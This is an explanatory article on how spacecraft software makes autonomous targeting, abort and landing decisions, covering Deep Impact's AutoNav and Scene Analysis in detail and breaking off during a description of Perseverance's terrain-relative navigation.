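# Autonomous abort and targeting decisions in spacecraft landing, sampling and docking

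## Why the spacecraft has to decide for itself

Autonomous abort and targeting decisions are choices that a spacecraft's software makes during the last part of a landing, docking or sampling attempt, without waiting for a command from Earth. The software may pick the exact point to aim for, call off the approach, or continue even though something on board has broken. Engineers write the rules for these choices months or years ahead and test them at length, so on the day they mostly watch.

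Most of the evidence comes from a few flights. In July 2005 NASA's Deep Impact mission steered a 364 kg projectile, the impactor, into the nucleus of comet Tempel 1 at about 10 km/s, while a companion spacecraft flew past and photographed the collision. In October 2020 NASA's OSIRIS-REx lowered a robotic arm to the asteroid Bennu, touched it for a few seconds and backed away with a sample. In February 2021 the rover Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on Mars. In Earth orbit, automated cargo ships fly themselves to the crewed International Space Station.

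### Signal delay against time left

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. For a person on Earth to make a decision during an approach, a picture or measurement has to reach Earth, someone has to judge it, and the answer has to travel back. If that takes longer than the time left before contact, the spacecraft has to decide for itself.

Tempel 1 was 0.894 astronomical units (134 million km) from Earth when Deep Impact's impactor hit it, according to Blume's *Deep Impact Mission Design*. A signal took 7.4 minutes to travel that distance. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which led the project's engineering, reported that the impactor made its last course correction 12.5 minutes before impact. News of that burn could reach Earth about five minutes before the collision. Even if a navigator had spotted an error and sent a fix immediately, it would have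 arrived more than two minutes after impact.

When Perseverance landed on 18 February 2021, a radio signal from Mars took 11 minutes 22 seconds to reach Earth, according to JPL. The landing took about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, so when controllers heard that the spacecraft had entered the atmosphere, the rover had already been on the ground for about four minutes.

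The mismatch was worst at Bennu. According to NASA, the asteroid was 334 million km from Earth on 20 October 2020, so signals took about 18.5 minutes each way. OSIRIS-REx made its last check for danger 5 m above the surface while sinking at 10 cm/s, which left 50 seconds before contact. Burns and Lauretta (2025), in *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points*, recall the wait for contact as "nearly a minute". A signal's round trip to Earth took more than forty times as long. Controllers had lost the ability to respond in time well before that check. The spacecraft made its last two burns before contact at heights of roughly 125 m and 54 m, eleven minutes apart, and from 54 m a descent at 10 cm/s takes another nine minutes. News of the 125 m burn therefore reached Earth only a minute or two before the arm touched the asteroid.

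At Bennu, the low data rate was an obstacle as well as the delay. *OSIRIS-REx Begins its Countdown to TAG* (Enos, 2020) quotes Lauretta, the mission's lead scientist, giving the rate during the descent as 40 bits per second. At that rate, an uncompressed one-megapixel greyscale picture takes more than two days to send, so controllers could not have judged the landing spot by eye even without the delay.

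A short delay can also be too long if the spacecraft is fast and the target small. NASA built DART to hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 m across, when a radio signal would need only a minute and a half for the round trip between Earth and the spacecraft. Rehm's *SMART Nav*, written before the launch, explains that the engineers still ruled out steering from the ground because DART, at 21,600 km/h, would cover 540 km in that time.

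None of this strictly requires onboard decisions, since the ground could aim as well as possible, release the spacecraft and accept the result. The Deep Impact project repeatedly considered this option because an unguided impactor would have been cheaper. Blume reports that the project chose the self-guided version each time, because studies repeatedly showed that only late corrections gave high confidence of hitting a sunlit part of an irregular nucleus, where the companion spacecraft could photograph the crater.

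The spacecraft gets the useful information late in its approach. *Autonomous Navigation for the Deep Impact Mission Encounter with Comet Tempel 1*, by Mastrodemos, Kubitschek and Synnott, uses simulated images in which the nucleus is about 10 pixels wide 100 minutes before impact and nearly 100 pixels wide 11 minutes before impact. According to Rehm, DART's camera would not pick out Dimorphos until about an hour before the collision.

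Later corrections also take more propellant. Engineers measure a burn by its delta-v, the change in speed it produces, in metres per second. In *How We Hit That Sucker*, Owen (2006), who worked on Deep Impact's navigation, compares a burn to a blow from a giant croquet mallet. A sideways push of 1 m/s given 100 minutes before arrival moves the arrival point by 6 km (1 m/s times 6,000 seconds). At 12.5 minutes, the same 6 km takes 8 m/s, and the impactor carried enough propellant for about 25 m/s. Navigators therefore remove the big errors early, when this takes little propellant, and save some for the errors that only a close look reveals, when it is too late for the ground to help.

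### The space station is a different case

Signal delays are much shorter for spacecraft approaching the International Space Station, which orbits about 400 km above Earth. Even through a relay satellite 36,000 km above the equator, a signal takes only about a quarter of a second each way. Controllers and the crew can follow a cargo ship's approach as it happens, and both keep some ability to stop the ship or send it away.

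They lack constant contact and quick reactions. Relay coverage has gaps, during which the ground can neither watch nor command. A person needs a second or more to notice that a number is wrong, and longer to be sure that the fault is in the ship rather than the display. Near contact, that delay takes up a large share of the time remaining. A ship closing at, say, 5 cm/s crosses the last metre in 20 seconds, and it needs part of that time to stop and reverse. The ship's software therefore needs the power to retreat too. The case for autonomy is weaker here than at Bennu, so people can still intervene as a second line of defence.

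### Four decisions that people hand over

"Autonomy" covers several separate permissions, and a spacecraft may have one without the others.

One decision is where to aim. Deep Impact's impactor selected where on the comet it would strike. The simplest aim point available to it was the center of brightness, the average position of the target's bright pixels in an image. Perseverance found its position by matching camera images to a stored map of the ground, a method called terrain-relative navigation. It then picked the safest spot within reach from a hazard map, a grid of the surface, prepared before the event or during descent, in which each cell is rated for danger. Switching to another landing point during descent is called a divert, and Perseverance could shift its touchdown by up to 600 m.

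A vehicle in the middle of a divert cannot stay up, so it will come down somewhere whether or not the software has found a good place. It therefore matters what the spacecraft does by default when its decision software returns no usable answer. The impactor had a sensible default. Mastrodemos and colleagues explain that if the search for a good impact site found nothing, the aim stayed on the center of brightness.

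A spacecraft can break off an approach only if it has somewhere safe to go. Abort authority is permission, given in advance, for it to do so without asking anyone. OSIRIS-REx had this authority when it collected its sample. Its terrain-relative navigation software, Natural Feature Tracking (NFT), predicted where the arm would touch. If that point had been in a dangerous area, the software would have triggered a wave-off, an abort in which the spacecraft backs away so that it can try again later. OSIRIS-REx carried enough nitrogen, which it used to stir up the sample, for three attempts. A vehicle visiting the space station aborts with a collision avoidance manoeuvre (CAM), a preset burn that takes it away from the station. Planners also look for paths with passive safety, which means the vehicle would miss the station even if its engines never fired again. A rover descending to Mars under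 a parachute has nowhere to retreat to, so Perseverance could divert but could not wave off.

Both of these permissions assume that the computer using them works, so a third allows control to be taken away from a faulty main computer. Europe's cargo ship, the Automated Transfer Vehicle, carried separate computers that monitored the main ones and could send the ship away from the station on their own. This requires spare hardware, which the impactor, with one flight computer and a working life of a day, did not have. Its companion spacecraft had two computers, but Wissler, Rocca and Kubitschek report in *Deep Impact Comet Encounter* that cost cuts removed the communication link between them. After a switch from one computer to the other, ground controllers would have had to set up the spacecraft again and restart the encounter sequence, with signals taking 7.4 minutes each way.

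Finally, the spacecraft needs permission to carry on despite a fault. Spacecraft normally have fault protection, onboard software that detects failures and responds to them, for example by switching to spare hardware. As a last resort, it can put the spacecraft into safe mode, a minimal state in which the spacecraft stops its task, maintains power and waits for commands. A probe cruising between planets loses a few days of science this way, but one that is an hour from a comet loses its chance to study the comet. Wissler and colleagues note that Deep Impact could not call off the encounter and try again. Its designers therefore let it continue through faults that would have stopped it during cruise.

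When a fault occurs, the right choice between aborting and continuing depends less on the fault than on whether there will be another attempt.

### Scripted autonomy

Engineers fixed Deep Impact's sequence of events beforehand, and the onboard software computed only certain values. Mastrodemos and colleagues called this "scripted autonomy", a term they credit to a 2003 work by Zimpfer.

The impactor's script began two hours before impact. The camera took a navigation image every 15 seconds, and the navigation software, AutoNav, revised its estimate of the trajectory every minute. Engineers had chosen the burn times, and AutoNav computed a burn only when the script called for one. It worked out the size and direction of each burn, and for the last one it also worked out a better aim point.

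The script allowed for some uncertainty in timing. Nobody could know in advance how long a burn would last, so the camera kept taking pictures on schedule and AutoNav ignored those taken during the burn. On the companion spacecraft, AutoNav could also change when the fast photography started. The start had to be within about three seconds of the right time, but when the team wrote the photographic sequences, it knew the moment of impact only to within three minutes either way. On the day, AutoNav moved the start by about one second.

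OSIRIS-REx and Perseverance fit the same description reasonably well. The OSIRIS-REx team loaded every command before the descent and then sent a "GO". The software then adjusted two burns and made one yes-or-no decision about the place of contact. Perseverance's software timed the parachute's opening based on the distance to the target, but the later steps, starting with the release of the heat shield about twenty seconds afterward, followed in a fixed order.

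DART's autonomy seems to differ from Deep Impact's only in degree, though DART's engineers thought they were doing something different. Michelle Chen, who led the work on DART's guidance software, told Rehm that most spacecraft autonomy is rule-based, with a preplanned response to each sensor reading, and that DART needed more freedom. DART's software could command a manoeuvre whenever it calculated that one was needed, while Deep Impact's could do so only at three set times. But DART's software repeated the same steps about once a second (find the bright blobs, locate their centres, target the smaller one, predict, steer), and its goal never changed. The ground could also take over until the last half hour.

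A script is easier to test than open-ended software, because engineers can list in advance most of what it might do. But a script can still be complex. Wissler and colleagues write that the encounter depended on thousands of parameters being set correctly, and that a single wrong one could have compromised the mission.

### Estimating errors before the flight

To choose those settings, engineers need to know how wrong the spacecraft's measurements and burns are likely to be. The usual yardstick is the 3-sigma error. Sigma, the standard deviation, measures the spread of an error around its average. If errors follow the familiar bell curve, 68 per cent of them fall within one sigma of the average and 99.7 per cent within three. Deep Impact's navigators expected a 3-sigma error of 6 km in the path on which they released the impactor, against a requirement of 30 km. Roughly speaking, they expected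 to do worse than 6 km about three times in a thousand. (That is for an error along one line. For a miss in two dimensions, with the same sigma in each, the figure is nearer one in ninety.)

Mastrodemos and colleagues found that targeting errors followed a lopsided distribution rather than a bell curve for every shape of nucleus they examined. The misses were far out in the long tail, where rules of thumb based on standard deviations are least useful. So they used Monte Carlo simulation, estimating how often each outcome occurs from thousands of simulated runs with randomly drawn errors. They also did not know how the comet would be oriented when the impactor arrived, so they tried 124 directions for its spin axis with 72 orientations for each, a total of 8,928 combinations.

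Even so, estimates for the rarest outcomes are based on very few runs. In a batch of about 9,000 simulated impacts on a fairly smooth nucleus, two (0.02 per cent) fell in shadow.

The method also covers only what somebody thought to include. DART's team tried to get around this by simulating asteroids with unlikely shapes, such as dog bones and rubber ducks. Rehm estimates that they simulated 10,000 to 20,000 final approaches. In the early batches, DART tended to either hit every time or miss every time, whatever the asteroid looked like. That pattern points to a design mistake rather than bad luck, and finding such mistakes may be as useful as the percentages.

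Simulations of a spacecraft with abort authority count two kinds of failure. In a false abort, the spacecraft breaks off when it could have continued safely, and in a missed abort, it continues when that is unsafe. A false abort would have required OSIRIS-REx to descend again later, while a missed abort might have damaged the spacecraft and left it without a sample. For a given measurement quality, a stricter abort limit reduces missed aborts but increases false ones. Reducing both requires better measurements.

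## How Deep Impact chose where to hit a comet

Deep Impact's impactor could not abort, so its engineers did not have to trade off false aborts against missed ones. The software decided only where to aim, once for each of the three burns in the last two hours before impact. For the first two burns, it aimed at the center of brightness of the comet's nucleus, and before the last burn it looked for a better spot.

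Mastrodemos and colleagues describe the 2004 design, in which the burns came 100, 35 and 7.5 minutes before impact. In flight, they came 90, 35 and 12.5 minutes before impact, according to Kubitschek's *Impactor Spacecraft Encounter Sequence Design for the Deep Impact Mission* (2005). The simulations used the 2004 design.

### From a picture to a burn

An interceptor can steer into its target in two broad ways. With proportional navigation, it measures how fast the line of sight to the target is turning and keeps thrusting to stop the turn. With predictive guidance, it calculates both objects' paths and by how much it will miss, then corrects the miss with a burn. The Deep Impact team chose predictive guidance because it needs fewer observations and is less sensitive to large random errors. They also preferred a few separate burns to continuous thrust because the camera takes its best pictures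 when the thrusters are off.

Deep Impact's impactor depended on software called AutoNav for targeting. AutoNav came from Deep Space 1, a probe that flew past comet Borrelly in 2001. Don Yeomans, a JPL scientist on Deep Impact, told Space.com for *Bullseye* (2005) that it had been only a backup system on that probe.

The camera took a picture every 15 seconds, and AutoNav first had to find the comet in each one. It subtracted the camera's background signal, predicted where the nucleus should appear, and examined a square of 400 by 400 pixels around that point. The square was much larger than the nucleus because AutoNav used a star tracker and gyroscopes to estimate where the camera was pointing, and that estimate could be slightly off. AutoNav discarded every pixel in the square dimmer than 35 per cent of the peak brightness. It then averaged the positions of the remaining pixels, weighted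 by brightness, to find the center of brightness.

The 35 per cent cutoff was meant to remove the coma, the cloud of gas and dust around the nucleus. Mastrodemos and colleagues expected the brightest jet of dust to reach 1/32 of the nucleus's peak brightness, and 1/6 (about 17 per cent) in the worst case, so they set the cutoff at about twice the worst case. A higher cutoff would have excluded dust more reliably, but it would also have discarded more of the nucleus, moving the center of brightness toward the bright edge and making it jump around more from picture to picture. With a cutoff of 50 per cent, 0.2 per cent of simulated impactors missed a smooth nucleus. With 35 per cent, none missed, but 0.2 per cent hit a dark area, which was a much less serious failure.

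AutoNav had another method, Blobber, which searched the whole picture for connected bright patches and took the centre of the largest. This worked even if the predicted position was badly wrong, and it could reject cosmic-ray hits by their size. But a shadow across the middle of a nucleus can split its image into two bright patches of similar size. A small change in the lighting then makes the other patch the largest, and the aim point jumps across the comet.

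AutoNav then estimated the impactor's path. It did this every minute, starting 110 minutes before impact, using the 80 pictures from the previous 20 minutes. It calculated where the nucleus should have appeared in each picture if the current estimate of the path were right, then adjusted the estimated position and velocity to minimize the squared differences between prediction and observation. It also estimated any slow drift in the camera's reported direction, since such a drift can look like sideways motion.

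Using more pictures averages out more noise, but the comet turns while they are being taken. *Deep Impact* (A'Hearn, Belton and colleagues, 2005) gives the rotation period of Tempel 1 as 40.7 hours, or about 3 degrees every 20 minutes. As the nucleus turns, its shadows change and its center of brightness shifts. On a heavily shadowed nucleus, this shift could look like sideways motion of up to a few metres per second, which AutoNav would try to correct. In the simulations, imaging periods from 10 to 35 minutes worked about equally well for a comet turning this slowly, and longer ones did worse. The shift also grows with the size of the nucleus, so a larger comet was not necessarily easier to hit accurately.

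Finally, AutoNav computed the burn. It predicted how far the impactor would pass from its aim point with no further thrust, a distance that engineers call the zero-effort miss. Apart from small refinements, the burn is then a simple division:

delta-v = miss distance ÷ time left

This is why correcting a 6 km miss takes only 1 m/s at 100 minutes before impact. Errors in a burn also grow with the time left. The design allowed for an error of about 4 cm/s in that 1 m/s burn, which would grow to 240 m over the remaining 6,000 seconds. An error of 10 cm/s made 7.5 minutes before impact would grow to only 45 m. The team therefore planned the burn at 35 minutes mostly to correct the error from the previous one, and expected it to need about 11 cm/s. It would also leave the impactor on a reasonable course if the last burn failed.

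The impactor had no good way to measure its distance from the comet, because it was flying almost straight at the nucleus and its viewing angle barely changed. Its arrival time was therefore uncertain, typically by 9 seconds and possibly by 30. A sideways burn keeps shifting the impactor until it arrives, so an error in the arrival time changes where it hits. In 99 per cent of the simulations, the last burn was no larger than 13.5 m/s. After a burn of that size, a 30-second error moves the point of impact by about 400 m.

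### Why the center of brightness was not enough

An early version of the plan had no site selection. NASA's *Technology*, a page on the mission's website, reports 100 simulated runs in which every impactor struck within 200 m of the center of brightness. At that stage, the team planned to add an offset so that the impactor would avoid both the bright edge of the nucleus and the line between day and night.

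AutoNav could hit the center of brightness, but that might be a bad place to hit. The Sun was about 64 degrees off to one side as the impactor approached. On a smooth ball lit from that angle, more than 70 per cent of the visible disc is in sunlight, and the center of brightness is well inside the lit part. On a rugged nucleus, it may be in shadow because it is an average position, and the average position of two sunlit hills can be the dark valley between them. On a long nucleus with two lobes, the center of brightness can also be close to the edge, where a modest error means missing the comet.

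The software addressed this problem with Scene Analysis. According to Wissler and colleagues, George Null of JPL developed the first version and Mastrodemos extended it for Deep Impact. It used pictures taken shortly before the last burn. The 2004 design scheduled these pictures for 11 minutes before impact, but in flight they were taken 16 minutes before.

Scene Analysis first traced the outline of the nucleus by working inward from the edges of the picture until it reached pixels above the brightness cutoff. It then labelled each pixel inside the outline as bright or dark. A shadowed hollow surrounded by sunlit ground therefore counted as a dark part of the nucleus. The software treated the night side beyond the last sunlit ground as empty space because it fell outside the outline.

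The software then treated every pixel on the nucleus as a candidate aim point. It drew a circle around each one with a radius equal to the 3-sigma targeting error, which the engineers had worked out beforehand by Monte Carlo simulation. The circle covered the area where the impactor could be expected to land if aimed at that pixel. A candidate qualified only if a set share of its circle, typically 95 per cent, lay on the nucleus. For example, a circle with a radius of five pixels contains about 80 pixels, so at most four could be off the nucleus.

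The software compared the qualifying candidates by three criteria, in this order:

1. the most bright pixels inside the circle;
2. the fewest pixels off the nucleus;
3. the shortest distance to the side of the nucleus where the companion spacecraft would pass closest.

A lower criterion mattered only when candidate circles tied on the ones above it. On very rough ground few circles would tie, so the amount of sunlight would usually decide the choice. On a smooth nucleus, many circles would be completely sunlit and completely on the comet, so the last criterion would decide among them and push the aim toward the companion's side of the sunlit area.

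Mastrodemos had added that criterion after finding a flaw in the earlier version. That version produced more sunlit impacts, but it could choose a site where the nucleus would block the companion spacecraft's view of the crater as the spacecraft passed underneath.

AutoNav converted the distance between the chosen site and the center of brightness into a correction for the last burn. If no candidate qualified, AutoNav would keep aiming at the center of brightness, which required no new information because it was already tracking that point. Scene Analysis used only the picture and settings loaded earlier, so it didn't need a map of the comet or knowledge of its spin axis.

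### Testing the rule on comets that might exist

The navigators had no map of Tempel 1 to load, because even the sharper of the companion spacecraft's two cameras showed the nucleus as only a point of light until about 82 hours before impact. So they built families of imaginary nuclei, with mean radii from 1.8 to 4 km, and tested the software on all of them.

The Halley-like models were fairly smooth ellipsoids, twice as long as wide. The Borrelly-like models, based on pictures from Deep Space 1, had two lobes and large shadows, and the worst was 3.5 times as long as wide. The accretion models came from a theory of how comets form. They had extreme relief at every scale, with bumps up to half as high as wide.

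| Nucleus model | Aim point | Sunlit impact | Dark impact | Miss | Runs (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halley-like | Center of brightness | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% | 1,500 |
| Halley-like | Scene Analysis | 99.98% | 0.02% | 0% | 9,000 |
| Borrelly-like, worst case | Center of brightness | 90.75% | 6.75% | 2.75% | 9,000 |
| Borrelly-like, worst case | Scene Analysis | 99.88–99.98% | 0.01–0.1% | 0–0.05% | 100,000 |
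| Accretion | Center of brightness | 65% | 35% | 0.02% | 700 |
| Accretion | Scene Analysis | 97.28% | 2.7% | 0.02% | 9,000 |

The strongest evidence for Scene Analysis comes from the accretion models. Aiming at the center of brightness put about one impactor in three into shadow, and Scene Analysis reduced this to about one in 37. The smaller batch had only 700 runs, but chance would move a figure of 65 per cent by three or four points either way, which is clearly too little to explain the improvement.

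On the Borrelly-like nucleus, misses matter more than impacts in shadow. The miss rate of 2.75 per cent amounts to roughly 250 failed missions in 9,000. Scene Analysis almost eliminated the misses, presumably because the 95 per cent requirement kept the aim point away from the edge of the nucleus.

On the Halley-like nucleus, dark impacts were already rare without Scene Analysis, so it had little room to improve the results. The percentages correspond to about three dark impacts in 1,500 runs without it and two in 9,000 with it, which is too few to say how much it helped.

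Two discrepancies make some of the small numbers less trustworthy, but neither affects the comparison much. The miss rate of 0.02 per cent cannot be a simple count from the batch, because 0.02 per cent of 700 runs is a seventh of one miss. The Borrelly-like row for the center of brightness also adds up to slightly more than 100 per cent.

A bigger limitation is that the table gives the chance of success for each kind of comet, but nobody knew how likely Tempel 1 was to be each kind. If it had been certain to look like Halley, the simple aim point would have been good enough. Scene Analysis protected against the other possibilities, and it required little extra because the impactor already carried the camera, computer and thrusters it needed.

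### The limits that people set

The impactor carried enough propellant to change its velocity by a total of 25 m/s, which had to cover bad cases. If the flyby spacecraft had released it with the largest error the requirements allowed, 30 km, the burn 100 minutes before impact would have taken 5 m/s. The next burn would have taken 0.1 m/s and a very large final burn 13.5 m/s, for a total of less than 19 m/s. That left about 6 m/s for unexpected needs.

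Dust limited how late the last burn could be. Waiting improved accuracy, since a later burn used newer pictures and its errors had less time to grow. But a grain of dust hitting the impactor at 10 km/s could knock its pointing off in the middle of a burn. The team therefore required the last burn to finish at least 6 minutes before impact, when the impactor would still be about 3,600 km away.

This may be why the last burn moved from 7.5 to 12.5 minutes before impact, although Kubitschek does not give a reason. *Bullseye* reports that the first burn in flight lasted 21.5 seconds, and Kubitschek gives its size as 1.27 m/s. At that rate, a burn of 13.5 m/s takes nearly four minutes. A burn that long centred on the 7.5-minute mark would end about 5.6 minutes before impact, inside the period the dust rule was meant to keep clear. Moving the burn five minutes earlier removes the conflict and cuts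 the delta-v needed for any given shift by 40 per cent, but an error in the burn then has two-thirds more time to grow.

People could still change the camera's exposure times during the final approach, unlike the other limits. The team did not know exactly how much sunlight the nucleus would reflect, so it loaded alternative sets of commands. The "bright" set halved the normal exposure times and the "dim" set doubled them.

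Overexposure could have spoiled AutoNav's targeting as well as the photographs. Suppose the nucleus were bright enough to give twice the camera's maximum reading. The camera would record only the maximum, so a worst-case dust jet one-sixth as bright as the nucleus would read as one-third of the recorded peak. That is just below the 35 per cent cutoff, and slightly more overexposure would make AutoNav treat the dust as part of the nucleus.

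Thirty hours before impact, scientists and navigators who had been watching the comet for weeks met to choose the settings. At this "Summit Meeting", as Kubitschek calls it, they decided unanimously to keep the normal ones. The team had also built and tested commands for switching to another set, and could send them until three hours before impact. Wissler and colleagues report that the comet's brightness was within the expected range, so the team did not need the commands.

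This division of labour seems sensible. People could judge the comet's overall brightness from earlier pictures, with a day to spare. The shadows around a possible impact site became visible only minutes before the collision, so the software had to deal with them.

### What happened on 4 July 2005

Kubitschek gives the velocity change from each burn made in flight. Multiplying that change by the time left before impact gives roughly how far the burn moved the impactor's arrival point.

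| Burn | Time before impact | Delta-v | Approximate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 min | 1.27 m/s | 6.9 km |
| Second | 35 min | 2.26 m/s | 4.7 km |
| Last | 12.5 min | 2.29 m/s | 1.7 km |

The companion had released the impactor with an error of about 2.2 km, well within the 30 km requirement. Even so, according to JPL's *A Cyber-Astronaut's Final Moves* (2005), the impactor would have flown past the nucleus if it had made no burns. Blume had written before the launch that the companion's final aiming, accurate to about 2 km, gave a good chance of a hit even if the impactor could not manoeuvre.

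In JPL's reconstruction, the impactor's original path missed the nucleus toward the upper left of the picture. The first burn shifted the path so that it passed below the nucleus, which was still a miss, and the second burn put the impactor on course to hit.

The sizes of the burns fit this account. Correcting a 2.2 km error 90 minutes before impact should take about 0.4 m/s, but AutoNav used three times that. The designers had expected the next burn to be about 0.11 m/s, but it was twenty times as large. If the two burns pushed in roughly opposite directions, their shifts of 6.9 and 4.7 km leave a net change of about 2.2 km, the size of the original error. The first burn seems to have overshot, and the second to have brought the impactor back.

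Kubitschek does not explain the overshoot, but a small drift in the camera's reported direction could have caused it. An overshoot of 4.7 km in 90 minutes corresponds to a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s. At that speed, the false motion over the 20 minutes of pictures that AutoNav used would have been about 1 km, which is less than two pixels at a distance of 60,000 km. The nucleus itself was only about 12 pixels wide at this stage. AutoNav was supposed to estimate and remove such drifts, so this calculation shows how sensitive the first solution was to small errors but does not identify the cause.

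The mission's deputy project manager told Space.com that the team's confidence "just went sky high" once the first course-correction burn had "worked fine". By this account, the thrusters had passed their checks soon after release, so that burn was the only unknown left. But a burn can go exactly as commanded and still send the spacecraft toward the wrong place.

The three-burn plan corrected the error easily. If the second burn had failed, correcting a 4.7 km error 12.5 minutes before impact would have taken a little over 6 m/s, well within the propellant supply. The three burns together actually used 5.8 m/s, less than a quarter of what was available. A'Hearn and colleagues report that the impactor hit the comet with 6.5 kg of unused fuel, out of roughly 8 kg of propellant at launch.

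The Scene Analysis software chose the impact site from about 9,600 km away. JPL's reconstruction shows that the impactor would have hit the nucleus even without the last burn, so by then the software was only determining where on the comet it would strike. The impactor hit a sunlit area in view of the companion spacecraft, as the mission required.

The impactor struck near the southern edge of the nucleus as seen on approach, according to A'Hearn and colleagues, and the flyby spacecraft passed on the southern side. The last of the three criteria would have shifted the aim toward that edge if many sites were equally well lit. The result is what the criterion's designers wanted, though it doesn't prove that this criterion determined the site.

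Tempel 1 also turned out to be an easier target than the team had feared. The abstract of *Impactor Spacecraft Encounter Sequence Design for the Deep Impact Mission* gives the estimated size at the time of release as 14 by 5 by 5 km. A'Hearn and colleagues found that the longest dimension was 7.6 km and the shortest 4.9 km. The estimated length was nearly twice the true value only a day before impact, but this did no harm because Scene Analysis did not use it. Because the real nucleus was less elongated than even the Halley-like models, this one success is weak evidence of how the software would have handled the worst Borrelly-like shape. The simulations remain the main evidence for that.

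The dust limit also proved cautious. A'Hearn and colleagues describe a large grain hitting the impactor about 20 seconds before the collision and turning the camera away from its target. Ten seconds later, the control system had just corrected the pointing when another grain knocked it off again. The last picture to reach Earth, taken about 4 seconds before impact, pointed more than a full field of view away from the impact site. A burn in those final seconds would have been at serious risk. A burn 6 minutes before impact would probably have been fine, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

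### Two spacecraft, one site

The companion spacecraft also had to point its cameras at the impact site, but the impactor did not send it the location. In the 2004 design, each spacecraft ran Scene Analysis on its own pictures. These were taken at different times and from directions about 3 degrees apart, so the two spacecraft could choose different sites. In simulations, the companion's chosen site was on average about 400 m from the actual impact. The simulations also gave a 3.6 per cent chance of a 1,750 m error, large enough to put the crater outside the sharper camera's view during the best close-up pictures.

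Mastrodemos and colleagues calculated that sending the impactor's choice of site to the flyby spacecraft over the existing radio link would raise the chance of a picture with 7 m resolution from 95–97 per cent to about 100 per cent. The design still had each spacecraft choose separately. During the mission, the flyby spacecraft made its choice 4 minutes before impact instead of the planned 23, so the nucleus had less time to turn between the choice and the collision.

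Kubitschek, Mastrodemos and colleagues (2007), in *The challenges of deep impact autonomous navigation*, report that the two spacecraft independently selected the same site. When the impactor hit, the flash appeared within 31 pixels of the centre of the sharper camera's view. That is a pointing error of at most 62 microradians, including every source of error from both spacecraft, which is within the 100-microradian requirement.

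The companion then followed the site for 13 minutes, so the viewing geometry worked as planned. But the impact threw up so much fine dust that A'Hearn and colleagues, writing three months later, had still not been able to measure the crater directly.

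## How landers choose a safe spot during descent

A lander's software has to find a place where the vehicle will survive, while Deep Impact's had to find a sunlit place to crash. Perseverance had about 75 seconds to find a safe spot, from when its landing camera started working to when its wheels touched Mars.

Perseverance relied on a hazard map that people had made from orbital pictures and loaded before landing. Several Moon landers have instead measured the ground during descent and rated its safety themselves. This method detects rocks too small for any orbital map, but nobody on Earth can check the ratings before the lander acts on them.

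### Landing among hazards

Planners draw a landing ellipse, an oval on the map where the vehicle should land. Andrew Johnson, who led the work on Perseverance's vision system at JPL, said the ellipse was 100 km long for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity and about 15 km long for Curiosity (Zierler, 2023, *Andrew Johnson*). None of these rovers could steer around hazards during descent, so the whole ellipse had to be reasonably safe. Allen Chen, who led Perseverance's landing team, told Air & Space Magazine that NASA had wanted each earlier site "to be a parking lot".

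Jezero Crater has an ancient river delta, which is a good place to look for traces of life, but it also has cliffs, dunes and boulder fields. The landing ellipse there was 8 by 6 km, according to Gizmodo, and the engineers could not place it near the delta without including dangerous ground. They decided to accept the hazards and have the lander steer between them.

In JPL's *A Neil Armstrong for Mars* (2019), Chen estimated the chance of landing successfully in a good location at about 85 per cent without terrain-relative navigation and about 99 per cent with it.

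### Finding the lander on the map

The camera could not see the ground until the heat shield dropped, and the lander had to choose its target before switching from parachute to rockets. The planned timeline below comes from *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Update* (Stilley, Brugarolas and colleagues, 2018). The first two altitudes are measured from Mars's standard zero elevation rather than the local ground.

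| Event | Time after entering the atmosphere | Altitude | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute opens | 260 s | 8–13 km | 440 m/s |
| Heat shield drops | 280 s | 6–10 km | 160 m/s |
| Lander leaves its backshell and parachute, and software picks the target | 380 s | 2 km | 80–110 m/s |
| Touchdown | 430 s | 0 | 0.75 m/s |

The Lander Vision System, a camera with its own computer, worked for about 25 seconds before the lander left its parachute. It started at an altitude of about 4 km. Until then, the lander relied on its inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation 200 times a second. Adding up those measurements gives a position, but their small errors add up too. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (Johnson, 2021) puts the initial position error that the vision system had to remove at 3.2 km, which is far too large for steering around a boulder field.

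The vision system removed this error by matching pictures to a stored map. The U.S. Geological Survey made this map from pictures taken by an orbiting camera (*Mars 2020 Terrain Relative Navigation Context Camera Orthorectified Image Mosaic*). The lander carried the map at resolutions of 12 m and 6 m per pixel.

About once a second, the system took a picture and used the lander's altitude and orientation to redraw it as if seen from directly above, at the same scale as the map. It then selected patches with distinctive patterns of light and dark, compared each with many positions on the map, and chose the position where the patterns matched best. Descriptions of the system refer to these patches as "landmarks", though the software did not need to recognise them as craters or hills.

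According to JPL, the matching had a coarse stage and a fine stage. In the coarse stage, the system matched five landmarks in each of three pictures. Each landmark was 128 pixels wide, or about 1.5 km at 12 m per pixel. The system searched for each one in a window about 12 km wide, which was big enough to contain the correct match even if the starting position was wrong by 3.2 km.

In the fine stage, the system matched up to 150 landmarks per picture, each about 90 m wide. Small landmarks give a more precise position, but many places on Mars look alike at that size. The coarse stage made such small landmarks usable by narrowing the search to a window 600 m wide.

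Some matches would still be wrong, so the software discarded those that disagreed with the rest. It fed the others into an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for combining measurements of different quality. The filter used the inertial data to predict the lander's position at the time of the next picture. If the landmarks indicated a different position, the filter moved its estimate part of the way toward that position, by an amount that depended on the expected error of each source. The goal was to reduce the position error to 40 m within ten seconds.

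The large number of landmarks was a response to the Spirit and Opportunity landings in 2004. Johnson had worked on the camera system that measured how fast the two landers drifted sideways during descent. Their computer could track only four features on the ground. Johnson told Zierler that the software rejected one of the four during each landing, and that losing another would have left it unable to measure the drift. For Perseverance, his team wanted about a hundred features and built a computer that could handle them.

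The vision system also worked only under certain conditions, which limited the choice of landing site and time. According to Johnson's slides, the lander had to be falling at 60 to 115 m/s and moving sideways at less than 70 m/s. The ground had to slope by less than 15 degrees and look varied enough to provide landmarks. The Sun had to be between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon and within a 70-degree range of compass directions, because shadows that differ from those on the map can spoil a match.

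### Picking the target

The landing camera could not have found the rocks. It had a 90-degree field of view and took pictures 1,024 pixels wide. From 2 km up, each picture covered ground about 4 km across, or about 4 m per pixel, so a rock large enough to wreck the rover could fit inside one pixel. All of the lander's hazard data therefore had to come from people who had studied the site beforehand.

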